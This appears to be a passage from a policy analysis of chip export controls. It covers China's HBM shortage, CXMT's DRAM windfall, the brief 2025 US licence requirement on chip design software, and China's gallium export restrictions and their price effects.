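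Counting processors also overstates Huawei's position. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million processors have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a processor from 2022, while Nvidia's output in 2026 is equivalent to 23 million H100s. HBM explains only some of that difference, because each Huawei processor is also much weaker than Nvidia's current ones.

### Does the ban speed up Chinese production?

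Part of the argument that the ban is speeding up Chinese HBM rests on CXMT's low yields. Only a fifth of the HBM it makes works, and the memory is expensive, so a chip designer who could buy from Samsung would have little reason to choose it. CXMT is making it anyway because Chinese customers can't get enough elsewhere, and each production run gives its engineers practice. But the worldwide shortage has the same effect, because it would have left those customers looking for another supplier even without a ban.

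CXMT had also started before the ban. It began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, according to one of the people Reuters interviewed. A Chinese state fund set up in May 2024 has invested $2 billion in the company. Those efforts may have been a response to widely expected controls, but China had been trying to replace foreign chips long before then. The ban probably hastened production more than it prompted the research.

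Equipment limits constrain CXMT. It has no EUV machines, and American rules restrict many of the tools used to make and stack memory. But Patel and colleagues say CXMT can still buy Japanese equipment for making the vertical connections through a memory stack, and can use older bonding machines more slowly at little extra cost. AI Frontiers reports that the United States left CXMT off its Entity List after Japan lobbied heavily on behalf of Tokyo Electron. It also cites an analysis that CXMT has stockpiled enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

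Inexperience could explain much of the gap in yields, since CXMT is new to HBM3E and SK Hynix has made HBM for more than a decade. CXMT's low yields alone are therefore not enough to tell how much the equipment matters. A better test will come when CXMT's stock of tools runs down. If its yields rise and its output keeps growing after that, the equipment controls will have at most delayed it.

Epoch AI expects the delay to last several years. It uses forecasts that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia would then have about 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, down from 73 times in 2026. By 2028 Huawei's weak processors would increasingly hold it back, and the HBM ban would matter less. China's current shortage of HBM may therefore be the ban's greatest success, but it may also be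 the strongest incentive for Chinese firms to make enough HBM themselves that the ban stops being useful.

### Beijing's request for relief

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the Trump administration to relax the HBM controls as part of a trade deal. Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025) notes that the report relied on unnamed sources and that neither government immediately responded to requests for comment. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) says experts thought Trump might use the controls to secure a summit with Xi Jinping.

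Beijing asked for HBM rather than lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that memory was the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips. But Chinese officials may have asked for HBM because they thought it was the concession Washington was most likely to grant.

The request still suggests that the ban had some bargaining value. In August 2025, Chinese officials had reason to expect that suppliers would have HBM to sell them, since the talk of bloated inventories was only a few weeks old. Without that expectation, permission to buy HBM would have been worth little. The same permission might be worth less in late 2026, when suppliers are turning away much of the demand from customers they can legally serve. There is no sign that Washington agreed to the request, and the ban on separate HBM stacks remains in force.

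### If HBM becomes plentiful

The shortage will probably end eventually. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* forecasts that world DRAM capacity will grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028, though it describes a gradual fall in prices as unlikely for at least a year and a half. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the possibility that the industry will build too much capacity.

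A surplus of Korean and American HBM would make the ban more harmful to China, as the coalition's expansion did in the invented example. If Huawei still wanted enough HBM for 5 million processors, the ban would deprive it of up to 640 million gigabytes a year, minus whatever Chinese factories could supply by then, which will depend on CXMT's progress.

In a surplus, the ban would also begin to cost the sellers money. At Samsung's December 2024 price, 640 million gigabytes would bring in about $8 billion a year. SK Hynix and Samsung lose little of that revenue during the shortage. Samsung relied on Chinese buyers the last time Western buyers passed it over, so in a surplus it would have a strong reason to ask Seoul and Washington to reopen the Chinese market.

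## Ordinary memory chips: a shortage that enriches a Chinese supplier

The HBM shortage has spread to ordinary DRAM, which China can make in large quantities. CXMT, China's biggest DRAM producer, had 9.5 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Because the allied manufacturers can't meet demand, CXMT sells everything it makes at several times mid-2025 prices, so the shortage is funding a supplier outside allied control.

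### Why HBM takes wafers from ordinary DRAM

Memory makers print HBM dies and ordinary DRAM with the same machines. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* explains that a factory can move from HBM to ordinary DRAM by changing its masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Moving the other way is harder because HBM also needs equipment to connect and stack the dies. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron lose money when this equipment sits idle, so they have a reason to keep making HBM even when some ordinary DRAM earns more.

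Those three firms make over 90 per cent of the world's DRAM. CSIS cites projections that data centres will take roughly 70 per cent of all memory output in 2026. Some of that is ordinary DRAM for servers, so AI reduces the supply for phones and PCs even where no HBM is involved. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis analysis, forecasts that DRAM supply will fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by more in 2027.

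They also report that CXMT's average price rose by 63 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, 68 per cent in the fourth and 57 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Together these rises multiplied the price by 4.3. TrendForce then recorded a 58 to 63 per cent rise in DRAM contract prices in the second quarter, according to Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026). The Wire China cites a larger figure from Counterpoint Research, which found that prices of DRAM and flash memory (which keeps data when the power is off) rose more than sevenfold in the year to February. The figures probably differ because the trackers follow different products and mix long-term contracts with one-off sales.

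### CXMT's profits

CXMT made a net profit of 132.04 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a loss of 5.28 billion yuan a year earlier, according to its quarterly report as summarised in The Standard's *China's CXMT reports quarterly profit after Asia's biggest IPO this year* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.2 billion | −113% |
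| 2024 | $3.3 billion | −4.7% |
| 2025 | $8.6 billion | 37.8% |
| January to September 2026 | about $40 billion | 89.5% (third quarter only) |

In 2023 CXMT spent more than twice as much making its chips as it earned from selling them. By the third quarter of 2026, production costs took only about a tenth of its revenue, leaving a gross margin of about 90%.

Higher prices explain most of the change. In the first quarter of 2026, the amount of memory CXMT sold grew by 11 per cent and its average price by 57 per cent. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's cost per bit of DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, was still more than 30 per cent above that of the three leading suppliers. Its average price was only 5 to 10 per cent below theirs. In a normal market, a producer with such high costs would struggle to make money.

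CXMT has improved its manufacturing too. Its president, Cao Kanyu, attributed the company's results to larger output and lower unit costs as well as higher prices, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). He also said CXMT had signed long-term supply agreements with several major customers, which should protect some of its sales if demand falls.

### A tenth of the market

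The United States and its allies restrict sales of HBM to China but not sales of ordinary DRAM. Banning ordinary DRAM would do less harm per unit of Chinese demand than restricting HBM does, because CXMT could replace more of the lost supply. If Chinese buyers wanted a fifth of the world's DRAM, a domestic producer with 9.5 per cent of world output could supply nearly half of it.

China's output of HBM is far smaller. The highest estimate for 2026, 7 million stacks, is about 3.5 per cent of world supply if each stack holds 16 gigabytes. The lower estimates imply about 1 per cent. A Chinese buyer that wanted a fifth of the world's HBM could therefore get only 5 to 18 per cent of that amount from Chinese suppliers.

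The comparison treats all DRAM as the same, although CXMT can't make the most advanced kinds. A ban on ordinary DRAM would also be awkward to apply because Samsung and SK Hynix run some of their biggest memory plants in China. The South Korean government can give orders to the companies, but those plants are under Chinese jurisdiction.

### What the money can buy

CXMT held 285 billion yuan (about $43 billion) in cash at the end of September. CSIS puts the cost of a new memory factory at $15 billion to $20 billion, so CXMT could pay for two without borrowing. Its July share offering raised 58 billion yuan, but its operations brought in more than four times as much cash in nine months.

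The company runs three factories, two in Hefei and one in Beijing, which can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. It is building more in Hefei and Shanghai and negotiating funding for a second Beijing plant. Tom's Hardware reports that these projects could raise its total capacity above 600,000 wafers a month. Wang and colleagues expect slower growth, to 420,000 by the end of 2027 and 500,000 by the end of 2028.

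CXMT can't buy an EUV machine at any price. It makes its finest patterns by quadruple patterning, which uses extra processing steps to divide each printed line into four. ChinaTalk puts its technology at least three generations behind the leading suppliers'. The gap also shows in forecasts by Wang and colleagues, who expect CXMT to have about 17 per cent of the world's DRAM wafer capacity in 2027 but to ship only 12 per cent of the bits. Those shares imply that each CXMT wafer yields about two-thirds as much memory as a rival's, though new factories not yet running at full speed account for some of the difference.

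CXMT is still improving without EUV. It says a new process that entered mass production in September gets at least 50 per cent more dies from each wafer than the previous one (Global Times, *CXMT’s nine-month revenue surges over 700%*, 2026). It spent 11 billion yuan on research in the first nine months of 2026, 73 per cent more than a year earlier but only about 4 per cent of its revenue, so a lack of money is unlikely to be limiting its research.

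The equipment controls could soon become stricter. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The act's ban on immersion machines could limit CXMT's new factories however much cash the company has.

### Profits and China's HBM

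CXMT's profits could also pay for HBM production, but high DRAM prices give it a reason to make less HBM. ChinaTalk estimates that HBM becomes more profitable than ordinary DRAM only when the yield on the vertical connections through the stack approaches 60 per cent. It cites estimates that CXMT's yield would not pass 40 per cent before the end of 2026. Until the yield nears 60 per cent, CXMT would lose profit on each wafer it moves from ordinary DRAM to HBM.

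CXMT's owners may not put profit first. State-backed investment vehicles hold over 30 per cent of the company, and Wang and colleagues expect official pressure to move more of its wafers to HBM. They estimate that HBM's share will rise from about 9 per cent at the end of 2026 to 20 per cent two years later. The DRAM shortage may therefore slow China's HBM production at first but pay for the factories that later expand it.

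### Foreign buyers turn to CXMT

Memory accounts for up to 30 per cent of the cost of the parts in some phones and laptops, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Apple raised the price of one MacBook Pro by $300 in June. Engadget's *Apple reportedly testing RAM chips from US-blocked Chinese company* says Apple has since tested CXMT's memory for devices it would sell in China. HP, Asus and Acer already use small amounts of CXMT's memory in a few notebooks sold outside the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Three major PC makers now using Chinese memory* (2026).

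No American law forbids a private company to buy from CXMT. The existing restrictions cover sales to the US government and exports to CXMT.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies (the "1260H list") | Defense Department contracts with listed firms, and purchases of their products through others | Direct ban from 30 June 2026, indirect ban from 30 June 2027 |
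| Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 | Federal purchases of electronics containing chips from CXMT, SMIC or YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory | From 23 December 2027 |
| Commerce Department rule on advanced chipmaking | Exports for use in CXMT's advanced production | In force |
| Entity List | Would require licences for exports to CXMT | CXMT not listed as of mid-2026 |

The bans on government purchases also affect consumer products. A PC maker that sells similar models to the public and to federal agencies would have to keep CXMT's chips out of the government versions. In *The U.S. Moves Once Again to Ban Chinese Memory*, Zuhair expects this to discourage manufacturers from using Chinese chips at all.

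Apple has asked Washington for assurances that it will not add CXMT to the Entity List, according to MacTech's *Apple is testing DRAM memory chips from China’s state-backed CXMT* (2026). A listing would restrict exports to CXMT rather than purchases from it, but Apple would probably need to send CXMT technical information to approve its chips. CXMT could also find it harder to get American equipment and spare parts for its factories.

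Washington has sent mixed signals. In February 2026 the Pentagon briefly posted a version of its list without CXMT and YMTC, which S&P Global (2026) thought could make it easier for American manufacturers to buy from them. The version it issued in June included both, but that month the administration held off adding CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, according to a Reuters report relayed by AppleMagazine. Wang (2026) reports in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* that CXMT has sued the Pentagon to overturn its designation.

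In August a report claimed that President Trump would let Apple buy Chinese memory for products sold in China, and would confirm the decision after Xi Jinping's visit in September. *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory* (Evans, 2026) notes that the claim relied heavily on a single social media post. By early December there was no public sign that the administration had approved the purchases. On 19 November, *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) still described American buyers as weighing short-term needs against longer-term considerations.

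### The case for buying

ChinaTalk argues that the United States should welcome CXMT's memory in products made for the Chinese market. Every Chinese chip in an iPhone sold in Shanghai would free an allied chip for a phone sold elsewhere. Approving CXMT as a supplier would also help buyers bargain with the three allied firms. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that the coming price increases could be 5 to 15 per cent smaller as a result.

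However, CXMT has few chips to spare. Yang (2026), in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full*, warns that Apple might not get the chips it wants even with political approval. If Apple outbid a Chinese phone maker, that company would look for memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, and the global supply of DRAM would not increase. Apple's bargaining power is also limited, because a supplier with other customers waiting has little reason to worry about a threat to buy elsewhere. One of Nikkei's sources says CXMT's memory is no cheaper than its rivals'.

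The stronger argument for buying from CXMT is that, from 2027, it could add supply that consumer electronics firms would otherwise lack. ChinaTalk expects CXMT's Shanghai plant to concentrate on ordinary DRAM, while the allied firms are planning their expansions mainly for HBM.

### The case against buying

Opponents fear that American companies will become dependent on CXMT. If the allied manufacturers keep favouring HBM, CXMT could take over much of the market for cheaper DRAM. Carmakers take a long time to test and approve parts, so those that switched to CXMT might not switch back. MERICS's *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot* describes a possible new European dependence on Chinese memory in cars, industrial automation and medical equipment.

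China could do little harm now by stopping CXMT's exports, because the company earned 97 per cent of its 2025 revenue in China and Hong Kong. If foreign manufacturers came to rely on those exports, Beijing could threaten to withhold them, as it has with gallium.

Critics also object to financing a rival. ChinaTalk concedes that Apple's engineers would help CXMT make its processes more reliable, and that it could apply those lessons to HBM. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called a partnership between Apple and CXMT a "grave mistake". Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China* reports that in July lawmakers sought a ban that would extend to allied supply chains. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also oppose opening the market to Chinese suppliers, but they profit from the shortage.

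During the shortage, American orders would add little to CXMT's finances, because it can already sell all its output and has more cash than it needs for its next two factories. Foreign customers would matter more in a surplus, when their orders could keep those factories busy. ChinaTalk suggests admitting CXMT now and shutting it out later, but that would be hardest if manufacturers had already designed their products around its chips.

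### What a surplus would do to CXMT

The memory market has repeatedly swung from shortage to glut. At the start of 2023, the industry held 31 weeks of inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. ChinaTalk says another surplus is possible by 2028, while Wang and colleagues think the shortage could last through that year.

Lower prices would hurt CXMT before its rivals because it spends more to make each bit. At its third-quarter margin, prices could fall by almost nine-tenths before they no longer covered production costs. But prices had more than quadrupled in the three quarters to March 2026, and reversing that rise alone would mean a fall of more than three-quarters. In a deep glut, prices could settle at a level where Samsung still made money but CXMT did not.

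Losses didn't stop CXMT from expanding last time. Its capacity rose from about 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to between 265,000 and 290,000 at the end of 2025, although in 2024 it sold its chips for less than they cost to make. The city of Hefei had paid for about 80 per cent of the project's first phase, and its investment funds stayed through nearly a decade of losses. CXMT would enter the next surplus with its own cash as well as owners who have tolerated long periods of losses.

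Wang and colleagues forecast that CXMT will have about 17 per cent of world capacity at the end of 2028, the same share as a year earlier, because the allied firms are expanding too. If those firms cancelled everything they plan to add in 2028 and CXMT went ahead, its share would be about 19 per cent. If CXMT also reached 600,000 wafers a month by then, its share would be about 22 per cent, but it would need to keep buying foreign lithography machines to reach that capacity.

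## Chip design software: a control on a product that cannot run short

A software company can sell another licence for a finished program at almost no cost, whereas a memory maker can sell only as many chips as its factories produce. If a Chinese company can't get American chip design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA) software, the whole loss therefore comes from the export control. This makes EDA software the clearest test of whether a government can have leverage without a shortage. The United States came close to running that test in 2025, when it began requiring licences for EDA sales to China in late May and dropped the requirement in early July.

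### What the tools do

Engineers begin designing a chip by describing in code what it should do, and run simulations to check that it works as intended. EDA software turns the description into a layout of transistors and wires. Other programs check whether signals arrive on time, how much power the chip uses, whether the layout matches the intended circuit and whether a factory can make it. Engineers repeat many of these checks throughout a project because errors are expensive to fix after manufacturing. Some tests of AI processors would take weeks or months in ordinary simulation, so EDA companies also sell emulators, computers that imitate the chip, according to Cadence's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025.

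The final checks depend on which foundry will make the chip. Each foundry has a process design kit, a set of files describing its transistors and manufacturing rules. EDA companies work with foundries to make their tools fit these kits. When a foundry introduces a new process, a designer needs the new kit and usually a newer version of the tools. Designers can keep using an old version for years to design car chips for an old process, but it is much less useful for designing a phone processor for the newest one.

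MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025) puts the three companies' combined share of the Chinese market at more than 70 per cent, close to their 74 per cent of the world market. If these shares measure sales, they leave out unlicensed copies and give little weight to cheap Chinese tools.

Most of an EDA company's costs come before the sale. In the quarter to April 2025, Synopsys (2025) spent 35 per cent of its revenue on research and development. Its cost of sales, which includes hardware and customer support, was 20 per cent of revenue.

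### The letters of May 2025

On 23 May 2025, BIS told Cadence and Siemens by letter that they needed a licence to supply certain EDA software and technology to anyone in China, or to a Chinese military user anywhere. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk" of military use, according to a company filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*.

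BIS normally uses such letters to restrict sales to particular customers. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that applying them to a whole country was new. The requirement bound only the companies that received letters, but letters to three companies covered most of the Chinese market. Siemens complied even though its parent company is German, so the United States did not have to wait for Germany to write its own rule. Chinese customers also had almost no time to stock up, unlike the buyers of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines in 2023.

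Chinese companies could keep using the software already installed on their own computers, but they could no longer get updates, patches or other services for it. Tom's Hardware's *Chip design software giant pauses China sales and suspends financial guidance* reports that Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 May | BIS informs Cadence and Siemens of the licence requirement |
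| 28 May | Synopsys reaffirms its revenue forecast for the year |
| 29 May | Synopsys receives its letter and suspends the forecast |
| Early June | US and Chinese negotiators meet in London, and Trump and Xi agree by phone on trade and export controls |
| 27 June | China's commerce ministry describes the agreed framework |
| 2 July | BIS withdraws the requirement, effective immediately |
| 3 July | Siemens announces that it has resumed sales and support in China |

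### Design software for rare earths

The United States was negotiating with China at the time over rare earths, for which China had begun to require export licenses. In June, Kirkland & Ellis linked the letters to those negotiations and said the administration might retract them if relations improved. The consultancy Trivium China (2025) also thought the restriction looked like a tactic to force progress in the trade talks.

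Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025) reports that, under the June framework, China would review and approve export applications and the United States would cancel restrictive measures. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) describes the end of the EDA restriction as part of carrying out that deal. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the official military reason for the restriction, because a Chinese weapons laboratory was no less likely to obtain the software in July than in May.

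Beijing evidently valued access to EDA software, but the deal does not show how much. The framework covered several American measures, so Chinese negotiators may have cared more about others. Washington also badly wanted rare earths, which may explain why it gave up the restriction so quickly. In return, China promised to process applications under licensing rules it had only recently imposed. The EDA restriction may therefore have helped the United States undo a Chinese control without gaining anything new.

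The restriction caused trouble long before most customers' software licences would have expired. Cadence's licences generally last two or three years, so if their expiry dates were spread evenly, only about one in 20 would have lapsed during the 40 days between 23 May and 2 July.

Sassine Ghazi, chief executive of Synopsys, told investors that September that customers had begun to question whether to make multi-year commitments. They were unsure whether they could finish a chip design they started and send it to a factory. He said these doubts lasted longer than the restriction.

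The six-week restriction showed that a threat to EDA access has bargaining value, but it ended too soon to show whether withholding the software would deny China advanced chips for long. The disrupted design projects that Ghazi described come closest to evidence of denial, but customers who delayed a project in June could restart it in July.

### What the sellers lost

On 28 May, Synopsys forecast revenue of $1.755 billion to $1.785 billion for the quarter to July. It reported $1.740 billion, even though that included two weeks of sales from Ansys, a maker of engineering simulation software that it bought on 17 July. Revenue from design automation, the segment that includes EDA software, rose 23 per cent on the year before. The weakness was in design IP, the ready-made circuit blocks that customers license and build into their chips, where revenue fell 8 per cent.

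The gap between Synopsys's forecast and actual revenue was larger after the restriction ended. Its May forecasts implied revenue of about $1.95 billion for August to October, excluding Ansys. Actual revenue on the same basis was about $1.59 billion, roughly $360 million less, calculated from figures in Finviz's *Synopsys Q4 Earnings Surpass Estimates, Revenues Rise Y/Y*.

Even losing every Chinese customer would explain only part of that difference. Analysts had expected Synopsys's revenue from China to be about $830 million for the whole year, or just over $200 million a quarter, according to Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs*. Synopsys, including Ansys, still made about a tenth of its sales in China that quarter. Its Chinese revenue had already fallen by 29 per cent in the quarter before the letters. Ghazi blamed problems at a large foundry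 customer and the company's own choices about which IP to develop, as well as the export restriction.

Cadence did better than Synopsys under the same restriction. It beat its revenue forecast for April to June, a quarter that included 39 of the restriction's 40 days (*Exceeded Q2 Guidance for Revenue & Non-GAAP EPS*, Cadence, 2025). Its main EDA business grew by 16 per cent and its IP business by more than 25 per cent. Growth elsewhere could have hidden a fall in China, and Cadence later told investors that the restriction had hurt its business. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the trouble at Synopsys was specific to that company.

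Investors initially expected worse than 40 days of disruption, and a lasting ban would have cost the two American companies far more. Synopsys shares fell more than 10 per cent in two days in late May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025), and both companies' shares rose by as much as 6 per cent on 3 July.

### No waiting customer

EDA companies are always in the position the coalition reached in the invented example after expanding to 160 units. Each time the government forbids a sale, the seller loses income that would have cost little to earn. Blocking a Chinese licence doesn't get anyone else software sooner, so American chip designers don't gain from the control the way they do from a control on HBM during a shortage.

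Design IP is a partial exception because engineers have to adapt the circuit blocks to each foundry's process. Ghazi said demand for Synopsys's IP was "much higher than our capacity to deliver". Engineers freed from Chinese orders could work for other customers, but he warned that Synopsys couldn't redirect its IP teams within 90 days, and the restriction lasted less than half that long.

Chinese regulators also had leverage over Synopsys because it needed their approval to buy Ansys, which gave the company another reason to want the dispute settled. Ghazi said he went to China six times that quarter to work on the acquisition. Synopsys completed the purchase 15 days after BIS withdrew the restriction, though the timing does not prove that Beijing linked its approval to the withdrawal.

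A seller with unlimited supply can also be tempted to break the rules, because turning away a barred customer loses a sale that no lawful buyer will replace. In a settlement announced in July 2025, Cadence admitted 56 violations of American export regulations between 2015 and 2020, according to BIS. It had supplied $45.3 million of EDA hardware, software and design technology to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, when it knew or had reason to know who the real customer was.

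### How long China could manage without the software

If a ban lasted for years, installed copies would be only a temporary stockpile. Most of Cadence's licences would expire within three years, and its few perpetual licences do not include new technology. Customers who use Cadence's tools through its cloud service could lose access at once. Washington can also control renewals. Steinfeld writes in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that the American rules of December 2024 covered some design software and also software keys, the codes that unlock programs.

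Chinese engineers could get around an expired license key by using an unlicensed copy. Software is harder to withhold than lithography machines because one working copy can be duplicated for any number of users. But an unlicensed user gets no help from the supplier when a complex design fails its checks, and has to find another unlicensed copy when a foundry's new process requires a newer version. A company that designs chips with unlicensed software and sells them abroad also risks a lawsuit.

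Chinese EDA companies offer a legal alternative. In December 2025 Synopsys's management said that customers were moving to local tools where American restrictions applied, according to Futurum Group's *Synopsys Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Highlight Resilient Demand, Ansys Integration*. An article on longform.social reports that Cadence's latest annual report named Chinese competitors as a risk for the first time and listed six, including Huada Empyrean. That listing is weak evidence of what the competitors' products can do, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Synopsys's remark is stronger evidence because it describes lost business, but it doesn't specify how much business or which kinds of chip.

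To match the American companies, Chinese suppliers would need a reliable tool for every step of chip design, and the tools would have to work with the foundry's process design kit. Synopsys alone spent $1.7 billion on research and development in the nine months to July 2025. Chinese suppliers probably have their best chance with chips made by SMIC, because they can work directly with its engineers. They would find it harder to replace American tools for chips made on TSMC's newest processes.

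That difference matters for AI chips because, under existing controls, China already has to rely on SMIC to make its most powerful AI processors. SMIC's processes change slowly because it lacks EUV machines. As long as that continues, older versions of American design tools stay useful and Chinese tool suppliers have more time to catch up. The lithography controls may therefore make an EDA ban less damaging to Chinese AI chips. A ban might do more harm to Chinese designers of phone and other consumer chips that TSMC is still allowed to make.

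Huawei's record also suggests that a company can keep designing chips under restrictions for years. It may have designed the Ascend processors it released in 2026 with old copies of American software, tools from Chinese companies or its own programs. One can't tell from the processors which it used, or how much faster it might have worked with full access.

Repeated changes in American rules have given Chinese designers a reason to prepare for another cutoff. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of, then in November suspended that extension for a year. Counting the EDA letters and their withdrawal, the rules changed four times in under six months. Designing an advanced chip can take longer than that, so a customer choosing tools for its next project has to consider how the rules might change before the project is finished.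 If it switches to Chinese tools as a result, the next American restriction will have less leverage, even though the customer can now buy from Synopsys again.

Sales outside China may help the American companies bear another restriction. Synopsys (2026) reported revenue of $2.477 billion for the quarter to July 2026 and raised its forecast for the year because of demand from AI. Much of the increase from $1.740 billion a year earlier came from owning Ansys for the full quarter. Strong demand elsewhere makes the company less dependent on Chinese customers, but it doesn't provide a replacement buyer when the government blocks a sale.

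## Gallium and chipmaking chemicals: abundant materials made in one country

China and Japan have both restricted exports of chipmaking materials that were plentiful at the time. In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium, a soft metal used in specialised chips. By late 2026 gallium cost about 12 times as much outside China as inside, and buyers had almost no other suppliers. In July 2019 Japan tightened licensing for three chemicals it sold to South Korea, but South Korean chipmakers kept their factories running. They soon switched to other suppliers for one of the chemicals and kept receiving licensed shipments of the other two.

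### Where gallium comes from

Gallium has no ore of its own. Bauxite, the main ore of aluminium, contains about 50 parts per million of gallium, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary. Refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda to extract alumina, the oxide from which smelters make aluminium. Some gallium also dissolves, and it builds up as the refinery reuses the liquid. A refinery with the right equipment can capture the gallium on a resin, wash it off and recover the metal with an electric current. Some producers also recover gallium from zinc-processing residues.

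The world's bauxite contains more than 1 million tonnes of gallium, and producers made only about 900 tonnes in 2025. At the average concentration, 18 million tonnes of bauxite contain that 900 tonnes, before losses in processing. The bottleneck is refining, and China does about 99 per cent of it. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped making primary gallium between 2013 and 2016, and Ukraine probably stopped in 2022. Japan and Russia together make about 9 tonnes a year.

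Gallium was not short worldwide even in 2025, because Chinese plants had the capacity to make 1,600 tonnes that year and used little more than half of it. The market is also tiny, with a year's world output worth around $260 million at the Chinese price in June 2026 of about $290 a kilogram. Alumina refiners elsewhere had little reason to invest in a by-product that China sold cheaply and could easily make more of.

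### A small bill for a metal some chips need

The logic dies in AI accelerators are made of silicon, but lasers and radio chips use gallium arsenide, and power equipment for AI data centres uses gallium nitride. American industry used about 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, roughly three-quarters of it in integrated circuits and most of the rest in lasers, LEDs and other devices that emit or detect light.

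Those 19 tonnes would have cost about $5 million at the European price just before China announced its controls, and about $46 million at the June 2026 price. An extra $41 million a year is trivial for the American chip and defence industries together. As the cost-share equation implies, the main threat is that users can't get any gallium.

Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in certain lasers, and silicon-germanium is replacing it in some transistors. But Schnebele finds no effective substitute in many defence uses, where designers choose gallium compounds for their unique properties.

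### From licences to a ban and back

| Date | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences required for all gallium exports |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales to the United States, and a separate ban on sales to American military users |
| November 2025 | General ban on US sales suspended until 27 November 2026 |
| Early 2026 | Shipments to Japan stop for four months, then resume in May |
| 24 November 2026 | Suspension of the US ban extended to 27 January 2027 |

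The 2023 rules require exporters to tell the Chinese authorities who the metal's end user is. Traders told Fastmarkets, a price-reporting firm, that this effectively stops them from building stocks for customers they haven't yet found. Buyers therefore can't easily stockpile through intermediaries, which limits one of the main defences against an export control. The licensing also lengthens delivery times.

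China imposed the December 2024 ban in retaliation for wider American chip controls and suspended it after Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) reports that exporters still needed licences. Like the original suspension, the November 2026 extension covers only the general ban. The clause against American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

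The new suspension lasts two months and ends soon after the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Washington tightened its rules on China's access to AI chips through overseas data centres days before the Shenzhen summit that preceded the extension. Beijing warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Because the suspension is short, Beijing can bring back the ban by letting it expire. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, stressed in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had not dismantled its controls.

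Suspending the ban did little to restore the supply of gallium. Chinese exports were 130 per cent higher in December 2025 than a year earlier, according to Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Jan 2026* (2026), but that comparison is with the month the ban began. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) cites customs data showing that China exported only 6 tonnes in May 2026. All of it went to Japan and none directly to the United States, although the ban was not in force.

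Prices also suggest that China's licensing system mattered more than its ban on exports to the United States. In June 2026 gallium delivered to the United States cost $2,300 to $2,500 a kilogram, about the same as in Rotterdam, according to Fastmarkets figures in the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. If the ban had still been the main obstacle, American buyers should have paid more than Europeans. Buyers in both places were competing for the little metal available outside China.

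### Prices inside and outside China

| Date | European price per kilogram | Compared with the price in China |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023 | $250–265 | Slightly higher |
| 5 July 2023 | $265–301 | |
| January 2025 | about $575 (calculated) | |
| July 2025 | $850–900 | |
| June 2026 | $2,250–2,650 | About 8 times as high |
| November 2026 | | About 12 times as high |

The 2023 prices come from Fastmarkets, and the 2025 prices come from Argus' *European Ga, Ge prices surge on supply squeeze* (2025). Oikonomikos Tachydromos gives the June 2026 prices, and udn gives the November comparison, which also comes from Argus. Argus and Fastmarkets define their European prices slightly differently, but the difference is small compared with a ninefold rise.

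The price gap comes mainly from the controls. Gallium in China cost $288 to $296 a kilogram in June 2026, close to what it had cost in Rotterdam before the controls, and the Chinese price was falling. A worldwide shortage would have raised prices in China too. China has created a shortage for foreign buyers while its own industry has plenty. The effect of the controls is easier to isolate for gallium than for HBM, which was also short worldwide.

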